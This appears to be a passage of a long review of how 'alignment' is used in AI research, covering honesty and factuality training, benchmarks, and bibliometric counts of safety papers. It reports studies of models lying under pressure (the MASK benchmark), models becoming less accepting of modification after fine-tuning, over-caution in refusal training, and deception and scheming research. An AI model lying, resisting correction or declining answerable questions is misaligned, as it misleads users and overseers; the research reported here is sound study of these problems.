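Wang and colleagues found that small changes in a claim could make AlignScore give the wrong score. Given a passage that put the Blue Ridge Mountains at about 2,000 ft, it gave 0.98 to a claim with "2,000 ft" and 0.02 to the same claim with "2000 ft". It also gave 0.97 to a claim about Napoleon's marriage to "Mari Louze". They cleaned the data, added examples with altered names and numbers, and trained a different small model on about a tenth as many pairs. The new model did better on average across four benchmarks.

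Even a perfect score of this kind would say nothing about truth. AlignScore should rate "1923" highly against the brochure and "1932" poorly.

The name has already misled people. *Getting in Contract with Large Language Models* (Kaltenpoth and Müller, 2025) advises organisations on how to choose a model aligned with human, organisational and social values. It recommends alignment benchmarks, and cites the AlignScore paper first as a helpfulness benchmark and then as one that combines helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. AlignScore measures none of these, so an organisation that relied on it to screen a chatbot would learn whether the chatbot's summaries stuck to their sources, but not whether the chatbot would help a customer build a bomb.

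### Training a model to say "I don't know"

The second route was Anthropic's definition of an aligned assistant as "helpful, honest, and harmless". Askell and colleagues counted giving accurate information as part of being honest, so anyone who made a chatbot more accurate could claim to be aligning it. Yang and colleagues start from the same three words and observe that researchers had paid far more attention to helpfulness and harmlessness than to honesty. Drawing on Confucius, they say an honest model should answer the questions it knows the answers to and admit when it doesn't know.

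The researchers judged what a model knew by its answers, because they could not look inside it. They asked a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chatbot each of 8,000 trivia questions ten times. In the simplest version of the method, a question counted as known if at least one of the ten answers was right. They then fine-tuned the model to answer the known questions correctly and to apologise and decline to answer the others. Another version replaced the wrong answers with "I don't know" and used all ten responses to each question as training examples.

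A model could avoid every mistake by refusing to answer anything, so the researchers measured two things. Prudence is the share of questions that the model declines, out of those that it couldn't answer before training and still can't. Over-caution is the share that it declines out of those it used to get right. They combined these into an honesty score:

½ × [prudence + (100 − over-caution)]

The original model never declined, so it scored ½ × (0 + 100) = 50. A model that always declined would also score 50. The version trained on all ten answers did best, with

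½ × [67.7 + (100 − 15.9)] = 75.9

The model's accuracy fell from 73.7% to 68.9%, partly because it now declined some questions it could have answered. A version that stated its confidence in words scored 74.1 for honesty and lost almost no accuracy. Both versions were about as helpful as before on other requests.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge two simplifications. They treat a wrong answer as a sign that the model didn't know, and they leave out lying because, they say, models of the time seldom lied unless prompted or trained to. Their honesty score therefore depends on an answer key, so a model that sincerely repeats a falsehood from its training data loses points for dishonesty even though it is honest by their own definition.

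*Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) has since used the same phrase differently, defining "honesty alignment" as stating a confidence that matches the chance of being right. Researchers usually call this calibration, and Yang and colleagues point out that a well-calibrated model is not necessarily honest.

### How ordinary alignment training added false statements

*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024), a paper by a group mostly from Meta, reported that the usual fine-tuning followed by preference training, which it calls "alignment", could make a model less accurate. The group trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model this way, asked it for biographies of 183 people, and used a program to count the correct and false facts in each. The last column below shows the average percentage of facts that were correct.

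| Model | Correct facts | False facts | Percentage correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only, with five examples in the prompt | 15.3 | 13.5 | 53.1 |
| After fine-tuning on human answers | 21.1 | 26.8 | 44.7 |
| After preference training as well | 24.6 | 35.0 | 42.3 |
| FLAME | 25.9 | 28.5 | 47.9 |

Ordinary training produced answers with more correct facts and many more false ones, partly because preference training rewards long, detailed answers. On a more varied set of factual questions, preference training increased the number of false facts per answer from 29.0 to 34.6 but also raised the percentage correct from 38.6 to 41.6, so whether the model became "less factual" there depends on which figure one uses.

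Lin and colleagues found another cause in an experiment with a smaller model. They gave one copy of the model a search tool, which made its biographies more accurate, and trained a second copy to imitate those biographies without the tool. The second copy was less accurate than one trained on the model's own biographies. When they used preference training to favour the biographies written with search over the model's own, the percentage correct dropped to 23.5, compared with 41.6 when they favoured the best of the model's own over the worst. Their explanation is that training a model to repeat facts it never learned also teaches it to state things it doesn't know. Yang and colleagues had seen a similar effect when they fine-tuned a model on the answer key, including answers it didn't know. Its accuracy on questions it could previously answer fell from 100% to 87.7%.

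FLAME tries to avoid both problems. It first separates requests that need facts, such as a brief history of coffee, from those that don't, such as a story about a pig who goes to the moon. For factual requests, it fine-tunes the model on the model's own answers instead of people's. It then adds a second set of preferences, which favour the answers with the highest percentage of correct claims. The resulting model made 28.5 false claims per biography instead of 35.0, and the number of correct claims rose slightly. The gain in accuracy did not seem to make the model less helpful, since an automated judge preferred its answers to those of the conventionally trained model 51.2% of the time.

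InstructGPT had appeared to show the opposite, since it made up information half as often as GPT-3, but mostly in tasks that supplied the source text. Lin and colleagues asked for facts without supplying a source. The same kind of training could make a model more faithful to its sources but also more likely to make things up when it has none.

### Do the newer methods work?

"Factuality alignment" has since become the name of a line of research. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, rebuilt five of its methods, including FLAME, and could not fully reproduce the published results for any of them. The rebuilt FLAME still improved accuracy, but the judge preferred its answers only 37.7% of the time, so greater accuracy did seem to reduce helpfulness somewhat. The comparison is imperfect because FLAME's developers had not released their code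 and the original judge was no longer available.

Amatya and colleagues also applied all five methods to the same 8-billion-parameter Llama chatbot. Apart from one small gain, none made it meaningfully more factual. *FAITH* (2026) had reported consistent improvements, but in this test its version of the chatbot got the highest percentage of supported claims in biographies because it had nearly stopped writing them. Its average biography contained 0.4 supported claims, compared with 12.0 for the original chatbot. On a set of short, hard questions, the FLAME version was right on 21.5% of those it attempted, up from 18.1% for the original, but only because it declined more questions without getting more right.

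The scores were unreliable. The checking program looked for each claim in web search results and scored true claims it couldn't find the same as false ones. When Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against Wikipedia instead, the percentage of supported claims fell by about twenty points and the methods swapped places in the ranking. So researchers who want to measure truth end up measuring whether a source supports a claim, as AlignScore does, and they choose the source themselves. The program also gave credit for true but irrelevant statements, which appeared in two fifths of the long answers.

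These results are weaker evidence about large models. Amatya and colleagues tested each method in a single training run on a small model, and often trained for less time than the method's developers had. For one method, they used a tenth of the training its developers had reported.

### Fifteen dimensions under one heading

Some researchers now treat factuality as part of a model's alignment. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, measure 15 "alignment dimensions" in six domains. The two questions about alignment have a different answer in almost every domain.

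| Domain | Dimensions | What the model should match |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Refusing harmful requests; resisting prompts designed to get round refusals | Rules about harmful content |
| Factuality | Truthfulness; hallucination | Facts about the world |
| Stance stability | Belief consistency; sycophancy | Its own answers when the wording or the user's opinion changes |
| Social harm | Toxicity; bias and stereotyping | Norms against abuse and prejudice |
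| Controllability | Corrigibility; self-awareness; power-seeking; survival instinct; myopic reward; coordination with other AIs | Mostly, the wishes of those who oversee it |
| Instructability | Instruction following | The user's request |

Elcock and colleagues tested whether teaching a chatbot a new skill changes how it behaves elsewhere. They further trained four Llama and Qwen chatbots, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on mathematics or programming. They used three methods: fine-tuning on worked solutions, the same fine-tuning with a penalty for drifting from the original model (like the one in InstructGPT's training), and reinforcement learning with automatic checks of the answers.

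Ordinary fine-tuning changed the alignment measures by an average of 4.96 percentage points, up or down, and reinforcement learning changed them by 1.53. In a separate test on two of the models, the strongest drift penalty cut the average change from 4.68 points to 2.29, though it reversed improvements as well as damage. The comparison between methods is imperfect because fine-tuning used a learning rate two to four times higher, reinforcement learning included a small drift penalty, and the researchers ran each combination only once.

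The broad heading was useful here because a developer who trains a chatbot on mathematics has no particular reason to check whether it still refuses harmful requests or responds that it has no information about an invented person. Elcock and colleagues ran all the tests on the same models and found that safety, factuality and controllability were often among the domains that changed most.

Of the 60 combinations of model and measure, fine-tuning improved 28, worsened 30 and left two unchanged. The largest loss was 26 points and the largest gain was 18. A single alignment score would have hidden these changes, because they would largely have cancelled out. After reinforcement learning, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model resisted manipulative prompts better and endorsed fewer stereotypes, but it hallucinated more because it attempted more questions. It would be hard to say whether that model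 had become more aligned.

The heading can also hide disagreement about which direction is better. Elcock and colleagues define corrigibility as accepting correction, modification or shutdown by authorised operators, yet they score a lower rate of accepting modification as an improvement. A reader who saw only a rise in "controllability" might conclude that the model had become easier to correct when it had in fact become harder.

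### Lying and ignorance

The best reason to count honesty as alignment is that lying is a central concern of AI safety. People who oversee an AI system depend partly on what it tells them, and a system that misreports what it knows can hide its other faults. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests directly for such misreporting. MASK stands for "Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge", which specifies both what should be aligned (the model's statements) and what they should be aligned with (its own beliefs).

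Ren and colleagues wrote roughly 1,500 prompts that give a model a reason to misstate a fact. They then asked the model about the same fact several times in neutral terms and took a consistent reply as its belief. If the model's response to the original prompt contradicted that belief, they counted it as a lie. The rate of lying ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2, both leading models in early 2025. Some of the prompts asked for text that the user could use to deceive other people, so some of the lies they counted were also cases of the model doing what the user asked.

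Across 27 models, those trained with more computation had more accurate beliefs (a correlation of 0.87) but were, if anything, less honest (−0.60). This is good evidence that greater knowledge doesn't by itself make a model more honest. It also supports Ren and colleagues' complaint that developers present tests of accuracy as tests of honesty, since a model can improve on such a test by learning more facts without becoming less likely to lie.

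The case against counting accuracy as part of alignment rests on the same distinction. A model that gives the wrong year for a bridge because it never learned the right one needs better information, which a search engine could supply. In Christiano's terms, it may be trying to help and failing. If every such mistake counted as a failure of alignment, an encyclopedia with a wrong date would be misaligned too.

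Many false answers fall somewhere in between, because the model doesn't know and also doesn't say so. *I-CALM* (2026) cites an argument that the usual way of grading models encourages this. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a model should always guess. KnowRL, one of the methods that Amatya and colleagues rebuilt, changes the incentive by giving 2 points for a right answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. A guess with probability *p* of being right then earns on average

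2*p* − (1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 1

which is more than 1 only if *p* is above two thirds. A model trained this way can learn to decline without learning a single new fact. That makes admitting ignorance look more like a disposition, which alignment training is supposed to shape, than like knowledge.

In practice, it is hard to tell lying from ignorance. *LH-Deception* (2025), a study of deception in long tasks, has a second AI model look for "plausible intent to mislead for advantage", but infers that intent largely from the situation. If the model being tested had something to gain from a false statement, the study treats the statement as strategic, even though it could have been a mistake. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) calls both lies and mistakes "deception", then separates deception that serves a goal from deception that doesn't. "Deception" now covers honest mistakes, much as "alignment"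 covers accuracy.

The test that Chen and colleagues devised for Codex can sort these cases without deciding whether a model has intentions. *FAITH* focuses especially on models that have the necessary knowledge but fail to express it. If a better prompt would have produced the right year, and the model can tell that the user wants the truth, then the wrong year is a failure of alignment. If the model can't produce the right year but can tell that it doesn't know, it fails by not saying so.

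## What do counts of papers, authors and citations show?

The simplest way to measure a word's spread is to count the works that use it. On Language Log, Liberman looked up how many scholarly works used "alignment" in each five-year period from 1970. Because scholars publish more every decade, he also looked up "results", a word common in every field, for comparison.

| Years | Hits for "alignment" | Hits for "results" | "Results" for each "alignment" |
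|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–1974 | 19,000 | 200,000 | 10.53 |
| 1990–1994 | 207,000 | 362,000 | 1.75 |
| 2000–2004 | 644,000 | 799,000 | 1.24 |
| 2005–2009 | 1,080,000 | 856,000 | 0.79 |
| 2010–2014 | 1,220,000 | 760,000 | 0.62 |
| 2015–2019 | 1,200,000 | 1,260,000 | 1.05 |
| 2020–2024 | 967,000 | 1,800,000 | 1.86 |

Hits for "alignment" rose relative to hits for "results" for about four decades, then fell relative to them after 2014, when Russell and MIRI began using the word for AI. There are too few AI researchers to affect these totals, so the fall doesn't mean they were giving the word up. Figures from the Emerging Technology Observatory, a Georgetown University project that defines AI safety very broadly, imply that about 56,000 articles on the subject appeared between 2019 and 2024. Even if all of them used the word, they would make up no more than 6% of the latest hits. Most of the rest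 presumably come from fields such as genetics, optics and dentistry.

The hit counts are also unreliable. Hits for "results" fell by 11% between 2005–2009 and 2010–2014, when researchers were certainly not publishing less.

Adding terms about AI to the search removes some unrelated papers, but not all of them. For their review of safety research, *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two databases for papers that combined a term such as "machine learning" with any word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666 papers, added 117 by working outward from 11 influential ones, and kept 383 after reading. Some of the papers they dropped were about safety but applied to only one kind of product. Others had turned up because a search for "align" matches papers about aligning protein sequences as well as papers about aligning chatbots.

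Searching for a longer phrase returns fewer irrelevant papers but misses more relevant ones. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, adjusted their searches until about 90% of the results they sampled were relevant. Their final search for value alignment required "artificial", "ethics", and either "value alignment" or "alignment problem". They found a small literature that was growing quickly by 2019. But their search would miss a technical paper on value alignment that never mentions ethics, and every paper that uses only the word "aligned".

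### What the word covers in language research

Dönmez and Falenska (2026) give the most detailed count in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*. They use "sociotechnical alignment" to mean making AI behave in ways that society finds desirable. They started with 37,260 English abstracts from 2022 to 2025 in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing, and narrowed them down in four steps.

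- They kept abstracts that matched at least two of seven keywords: alignment, value, moral, feedback, reinforcement, preferences and sociotechnical. This left 1,089.
- An algorithm grouped these by topic, and they removed the groups that were clearly about something else, such as medical text or writing code. This left 790.
- Three annotators read all 790 titles and abstracts and found 497 that were about alignment.
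- Of those, 281 concerned both text and the social side of AI's behaviour.

The annotators rejected 293 of the 790 papers, or 37%, even though each had matched two keywords and passed a topic filter. A count based on keywords alone would have been much too high.

This error would matter little for measuring growth if it inflated every year's count by the same proportion, but it changes as the word's meaning changes. Suppose a keyword matches 100 papers one year and 300 five years later, and the share about AI alignment rises from 20% to 80%. The keyword count triples, while the number of relevant papers grows twelvefold, from 20 to 240.

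The 37% also leaves out papers that the search missed. The first step excluded abstracts that used "alignment" but none of the other six keywords, and kept abstracts that used "moral" and "preferences" without mentioning alignment. Dönmez and Falenska were looking for papers on a subject, so their figures can't show how often people use the word.

The annotators also labelled the behaviour that each of the 281 papers wanted from an AI system, such as safety or fairness. The most common label was "underspecified", meaning that the abstract did not make this clear. The annotators assigned labels from abstracts alone, so some of these papers may explain the behaviour later on. But the researchers then read many of the papers and found the same vagueness, with terms such as "values" and "safety" used for quite different aims.

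To see what the papers were about, they had an algorithm sort the abstracts by vocabulary. It produced ten clusters.

| Cluster | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Bias, truthfulness and stereotypes | 45 | 16% |
| RLHF and reward models | 39 | 14% |
| Preference data and ranking of answers | 36 | 13% |
| Jailbreaks and protection against harmful behaviour | 32 | 11% |
| Theories and datasets of values | 28 | 10% |
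| Personalization | 25 | 9% |
| Moral beliefs and moral psychology | 22 | 8% |
| Training in several languages | 21 | 7% |
| Factuality and consistency in dialogue | 17 | 6% |
| Culture | 16 | 6% |

None of the ten clusters has more than a sixth of the papers. Two clusters, with 75 papers between them, are about training on preferences, and three, with 66 papers, are about values, morals and culture. No cluster is specifically about controlling AI that is more capable than people, the problem for which MIRI adopted the word "alignment".

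These shares describe only part of one research community's work. People who study the control of very capable AI often publish elsewhere. Limiting the selection to text also excluded papers on matching images to captions, and limiting it to social questions excluded purely technical papers. The table shows that the meanings of "alignment" vary even within this narrow selection, but not which meaning is most common in machine learning.

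### Counting safety papers instead

Another approach is to classify papers by topic, whether or not they use the word. In 2026 a tracking project did this for all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three of the largest machine learning conferences. It used a language model to sort the papers, based on their titles and abstracts, into AI safety, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities.

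The count includes 2,328 papers classified as AI safety. AI safety papers made up 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019 (9 papers), 1.5% in 2023 (101) and 4.2% in 2024. In 2026, before that year's NeurIPS, they made up 8.3% (999).

Only 457 of the 2,328 safety papers, about a fifth, were on "alignment training". More, 657, were on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Dönmez and Falenska's clusters include bias and factuality as kinds of alignment, but the tracker doesn't count fairness or truthfulness as safety. Those two clusters hold 62 of the 281 papers, so the tracker would probably exclude up to about a fifth of them.

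Some of the growth may come from changes in wording. The FLAN and T0 papers did not present training on instructions as alignment in 2021. A similar paper today might use that word in its abstract, and a language model that sees only the title and abstract might then classify it as safety research. The tracker can't distinguish new safety research from familiar research under a new name. Renaming seems unlikely to explain all of the 25-fold increase in share, especially since categories such as deception and tests for dangerous capabilities barely existed in the early years. But it could explain a good part of the growth in "alignment training".

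The result also depends on how much of a paper must be about safety for it to count. PIRA Blog's *What ICLR 2026 Is Really About* (2026) found "a safety / alignment / jailbreak signal" in 17.6% of the ICLR posters it examined, about twice the tracker's 8.3% for 2026. A poster can show such a signal without being mainly about safety, and the same poster could also count towards robustness or security.

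### Why the totals differ so much

ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 articles related to AI safety between 2018 and 2023, compared with the tracker's 2,328 over a slightly later period. ETO covers journals and many other sources as well as conferences, and it defines AI safety much more broadly, as research on making AI systems do their job "with minimal adverse side effects" in real conditions. Alignment with human values and intentions is one part of this, along with explaining a system's decisions, making it robust to noisy data, removing bias, testing it where people will use it, and helping it coordinate with humans.

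ETO finds more papers than the tracker, but they make up a smaller share of the research it covers, about 2%. The share is smaller because ETO's total includes all English-language AI articles, including applied work that the three conferences rarely publish. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports that nearly 200,000 articles between 2019 and 2024, roughly a tenth of AI research, were about medicine.

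ETO's method may also exaggerate growth. Its staff first labelled a set of articles by hand. ETO then wrote simple rules that predicted these labels, kept the rules that were right at least 74% of the time, and used them to train a classifier. Most of the rules relied on keywords, but ETO gives publication year as an example of another clue. If the classifier learned that a recent article is more likely to be about safety, the method produced some of the 312% growth from 2018 to 2023 that ETO reports.

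Changes to the data can affect counts more than changes in research do. In ETO's figures for 2018–2023, about 13,500 articles (30%) had an American author. In its figures for 2019–2024, 11,829 (21%) did. American output grew by 66% over the later period, so replacing 2018 with 2024 should have raised the total. The fall must come from a change in the data or the method, and ETO revised its information on authors' affiliations between the two releases.

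At the other extreme, the review *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) included 85 papers. The literature on "AI alignment" can therefore appear to have fewer than a hundred papers or, if one treats AI safety as the same thing, more than 50,000.

Much of the work by people who use the word in MIRI's sense also appears outside conferences and journals. One collection of alignment research contained 707 preprints and 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum. The conference tracker lists only nine papers under "control", meaning methods for using an AI safely even if it is hostile, though control is an active subject elsewhere.

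### Who writes with whom

Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics both say they want AI to be aligned with human values. Safety researchers tend to study control, deception and catastrophic risks, while ethics researchers tend to study bias, accountability and harm to particular groups. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) measured how often the two groups write papers together.

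One study searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. About 11,800 papers matched at least one. A language model then discarded those not mainly about either field, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. A paper counted as "pure safety" if all its matches were safety keywords, "pure ethics" if all were ethics keywords, and "mixed" otherwise. Authors got their labels from their papers in the same way.

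Roytburg and Miller added the language model because the keywords had done badly in a test on 225 papers they had labelled by hand. The safety keywords found 90.7% of the safety papers but had a false-positive rate of 41.3%. The ethics keywords found 80% of the ethics papers and had a false-positive rate of 56%. The model later discarded 65% of the keyword matches from language-processing conferences, 47% of those from NeurIPS and 2% of those from ICLR. NeurIPS and ICLR publish similar research, so the gap between them suggests that the filtering did not work the same way for every conference.

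Roytburg and Miller's best-known result is that, among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of co-authorship links joined two safety researchers or two ethics researchers. They chose not to use citations, which they considered a noisy sign of intellectual influence, although people sometimes describe their work as a citation study. Two groups could read and cite each other constantly without writing a paper together.

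The 83.1% needs some unpacking. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' links were with other safety researchers, and that 68.2% of ethics researchers' links were with other ethics researchers. All three percentages fit the following division of every 100 links:

| Link | Number out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Safety with safety | 47 |
| Ethics with ethics | 36 |
| Safety with ethics | 17 |

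Here 47 ÷ (47 + 17) gives about 73%, 36 ÷ (36 + 17) gives about 68%, and 47 + 36 makes 83. The three percentages are consistent only if no links involve mixed authors. Yet 51% of authors with at least two papers were mixed, so the calculation must have either left them out or assigned each of them to one side. Either way, the 83.1% doesn't show that four fifths of all collaborations were among specialists.

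Some clustering would occur even if researchers ignored the division. Safety researchers account for about 55% of the ends of these links and ethics researchers for about 45%, so random pairing would put

0.55² + 0.45² ≈ 0.51

or 51% of the links within one group. The observed figure is well above that, but part of the excess is built into the method. Two people who write both of their papers together automatically get the same label, because the label comes from those papers.

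Roytburg and Miller also counted how many pairs of authors were linked by a chain of up to five co-authorships. They found such a chain for 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers, 16.9% of pairs with one researcher from each field, and 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers. So an ethics researcher was slightly more likely to be linked to a safety researcher than to another ethics researcher. The data support a tendency to work within one's own field, but they also show that safety researchers are more densely connected than ethics researchers.

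The texts of AI ethics and AI safety papers seem to be growing more alike. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,770 ethics papers from two ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers. Of the safety papers, 383 came from their earlier review, which had started from a keyword search, and the rest came from a list of laboratories and researchers. They turned each title and abstract into an embedding and measured the cosine similarity between the two sets for each year.

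Safety and ethics papers became more similar, mainly because safety papers moved closer to the average ethics paper. Their vocabularies still differ, with ethics papers using words such as "injustice" and "recourse" and safety papers using words such as "catastrophic" and "backdoor". Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that some of the recent convergence may come from AI writing tools, which make prose more uniform.

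Both comparisons divide researchers into safety and ethics, so neither separates the meanings of "alignment". Someone who aligns images with captions belongs to neither group, and someone who trains chatbots on preferences counts as a safety researcher whatever they mean by the word.

### Who cites whom

There is less research on citations. ETO found that the average AI safety article was cited 28 times, compared with 16 for the average AI article. But ETO's category is broad, and an article on explaining medical diagnoses counts the same as one on superintelligence. The average therefore shows that researchers pay attention to work in the category, but not which part of it they cite or why.

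Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) used citations to choose what to read for *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*. They began with four influential papers, including those that introduced InstructGPT and the "helpful, honest, and harmless" assistant, and gathered 576 papers on value alignment from 2016 to 2024 that cited them. They kept 94, both because they dropped papers that mentioned value alignment only in passing and because they had limited time to read.

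Two people read each of the 94 papers and answered a list of questions about it. By their count, 79% of the papers neither defined nor described "values", 82% used people's preferences as a stand-in for values, and 91% did not specify which group's values they referred to.

The 82% partly reflects how Smart and colleagues chose the papers. Three of their four starting points are about training AI on human preferences, so papers that cite them are likely to use preferences too. A sample that started from Russell's or Gabriel's work might give a quite different figure.

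The 79% figure depends on a judgment that the readers found difficult. They agreed about three quarters of the time on whether a paper defined values, which gives a score of 0.22 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This score tends to be low when most papers get the same answer, so it overstates their disagreement. Even so, the evidence that most of these papers do not define values is stronger than the evidence for the exact percentage.

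None of this work traces the word itself from one paper to another. A citation study could test the claim that nearly every current use of "AI alignment" comes at least partly from MIRI, by checking how often papers that use the phrase lead back to MIRI's documents, to Russell or to Christiano. The conference tracker lists citation network analysis as possible future work.

### How conferences file papers

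Conferences sort papers by subject, but their categories don't always separate alignment from other topics. ICLR's *Call for Papers* for 2026 lists "societal considerations including fairness, safety, privacy" among its topics and does not mention alignment. On the submission form, authors could choose an area called "alignment, fairness, safety, privacy, and societal considerations". A count of papers in that area therefore covers all five subjects.

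The papers that authors submitted to this area include one on an attack against image-compression software, one on a watermark for AI-generated pictures, and one on a mathematical model of how to oversee an AI that might be hostile. A paper on training a coding model from unreliable human feedback was filed under "transfer learning, meta learning, and lifelong learning" instead. The area therefore includes work that few people would call alignment and misses some that many would.

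Counts based on authors' keywords can also miss papers, because authors write the same keyword in different ways. Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview*, which covers 19,809 submissions, lists "Large Language Models" (1,053 uses), "LLM" (726), "Large Language Model" (459), "large language models" (382) and "LLMs" (329) among the most common keywords. Counting only the first would find about a third of these uses. A careful count of alignment papers has to include such variants and also separate the different subjects that share the word "alignment".

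The organisers of the alignment track at AAAI-26 write in their call, reproduced on Language Log, that the goals and actions of AI systems should be "aligned with human values". They invite work on modelling people's preferences, overseeing AI, security, interpretability, governance, superintelligence, evaluation and public participation. The programme (AAAI, 2025) includes talks on whether AI can solve the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, on models that reason for longer than they need to, and on answering medical questions from images. Safety researchers could argue for including the first two, but the third appears mainly to test ability.

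Jha and colleagues recommend that large conferences divide alignment into separate areas, each with its own reviewers, and that authors state what they are aligning and how they measure it. They recommend this cautiously because they do not want conferences to treat their three ideals as the only possible ones. If conferences adopted these recommendations, their records would be much more useful for counting papers, but only those submitted after the change.

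### A count that would separate the meanings

No published study seems to separate the meanings of "alignment" and count each one by year. *Predicting Long-Term Citations from Short-Term Linguistic Influence* (2022) does something similar for other words. It identifies 2,910 changes of meaning in research on language processing and estimates when each took place. "Attention", for example, moved from its everyday sense to its technical one around 2015, soon after Bahdanau and colleagues used it for their translation program.

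A method from *Word-Centered Semantic Graphs for Interpretable Diachronic Sense Tracking* (2026) goes further and estimates how common each meaning is. For each period, it builds a network of words related to the target word and divides the network into clusters, each of which stands for one meaning. The share of a meaning is

number of words in its cluster ÷ number of words in all the clusters

Suppose the network for "alignment" in 2014 had 30 words about translation, such as "sentence" and "bilingual", and 10 about people's values. The values sense would get a share of 10 ÷ 40, or 25%. To follow a meaning over time, the method matches each cluster with the earlier cluster that has the most words in common with it. (The paper calls this step "cluster alignment", in the old matching sense.)

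The method could show when a new meaning appeared, but it is less suited to measuring how often people use that meaning. A meaning with a large vocabulary gets a large cluster even if few papers use it. The method might also put "helpful" and "harmless" in a different cluster from "preferences" and "reward", although all four words belong to the same kind of chatbot training.

A more direct study would have people read a sample of the papers. Researchers could find every paper that uses a form of "align" at the same conferences each year from 2012, before the AI sense spread, and draw 300 at random from each year. Two readers would then record what is being aligned in each paper and to what. They could answer "unclear" or record more than one meaning per paper.

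Suppose that 12,000 papers used the word in a given year, and that 120 of the 300 in the sample were about aligning a model with people's preferences. The estimated share would be 40%, with a margin of error of about

1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 300) ≈ 0.055

or 5.5 percentage points. That makes roughly 4,800 papers, give or take about 700. This would be precise enough to show a large change from one year to the next, though not a small one.

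A language model could label the remaining papers if the readers checked a sample of its work. When Roytburg and Miller compared their model's decisions about which papers to keep with those of two people, the agreement scores were 0.91 and 0.94 out of 1. Telling apart several meanings of "alignment" would probably be harder than deciding whether a paper is about safety or ethics at all.

The study would also need a second sample, chosen by what researchers did rather than by the words they used. It could include every paper that fine-tunes a language model on instructions, whether or not it mentions alignment. If the number of such papers grew but the share described as "alignment" work stayed the same, the growth would reflect more research rather than a new name. If the share rose from 5% to 60%, much of the apparent growth in alignment research would come from relabeling.

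## Has the broad use helped or confused research on AI safety?

Many researchers have joined those who worry about very capable AI since 2014, and many of the newcomers work on something they call alignment. Whether the shared name helped depends on what the newcomers would have done without it, which nobody has measured. Those who think the broad use helped and those who think it confused research both rely on recollections, arguments about the concept, and experiments that test whether improving one kind of alignment also improves another.

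### What a broad word offers

Other fields manage well enough with broad names. A commenter who disagreed with Grietzer (2024), *The Problem With the Word 'Alignment'*, gave the example of "ethics" under a forum copy of the essay. An ethicist may be writing rules for organ donation or asking whether moral claims can be true, but "ethics" is still more specific than "philosophy". Another forum participant wanted to keep a broad definition of "alignment" to remind AI companies that their obligations go beyond making AI do what people want, but conceded that this argument seemed lost.

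A shared name also makes sense if the same work serves several aims. Jha and colleagues think the meanings of "alignment" conflict, but they grant that this sometimes happens. Filtering a model's training data can reduce both social harms and the risk of an AI takeover without making the model much less useful. Outside evaluators can check whether a model works against people, contains a backdoor planted by a dishonest developer, or is unreliable.

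In *What just happened?* (2026), Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, recounts Paul Christiano's argument that researchers can learn about future AI systems by studying today's. Christiano thought that people might build AI as generally capable as humans without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence. If so, researchers could do useful work without waiting for a new kind of machine. Ngo severely criticizes what followed, but he thinks events have confirmed the prediction. Someone who makes a chatbot more honest may therefore be working on an early version of the system that MIRI feared.

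There is less evidence that the word itself recruited anyone. Safety papers became far more common at the large conferences after 2019, but chatbots also became famous in those years, which would have drawn researchers to the subject under any name. Ngo thinks Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, moved into alignment research largely because of a narrower concept, "situational awareness", which he began to take seriously after a talk at the company. The term means a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether people are testing it.

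In Ngo's other example, by contrast, the broad meaning of "alignment" brought safety researchers to a product. In 2021 John Schulman, another OpenAI co-founder, was building WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet. Ngo remembers him presenting it as alignment work, arguing that a model that can look things up will be more honest. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined the project, and ChatGPT later reused much of its code.

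### An empty signifier?

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *The Empty Signifier Problem*, compare "alignment" to what the political theorist Ernesto Laclau called an empty signifier. Such a word has no fixed meaning and rallies people who want different things, while powerful groups decide what it means in practice. Few people object to aligning AI with human values when those values are left unspecified.

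Researchers can't leave "alignment" vague when they collect data, because a contractor comparing two answers needs to know what to look for. According to Kirk and colleagues, researchers choose whether to ask about a general goal or a named trait, and whether to define it themselves or let the contractors interpret it.

| | Researchers define it in detail | Raters interpret it |
|---|---|---|
| General goal | OpenAI asked which summary was best, with guidelines on what makes a summary good | Chatbot Arena asks visitors which of two answers is better |
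| Named trait | OpenAI told reviewers how ChatGPT should handle political controversy | Anthropic asked for the more helpful or less harmful answer and largely left those words open |

The second decision determines what a disagreement between raters means. A rater who dissents has probably made a mistake if the researchers have defined a good answer, but the dissent is part of the result if they want to know what people think. Models trained on these two kinds of data can both be called "aligned with human values".

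Laclau's term "empty signifier" is too strong for much of the technical work on alignment. Ouyang and colleagues said they had aligned InstructGPT to their contractors' preferences, which is a specific target. Laclau's other term, "floating signifier", means a word whose meaning shifts with context, and it describes such uses better. "Empty" does fit the statements of purpose that open many papers. It also fits most of the value alignment papers that Smart and colleagues reviewed, because they don't define "values".

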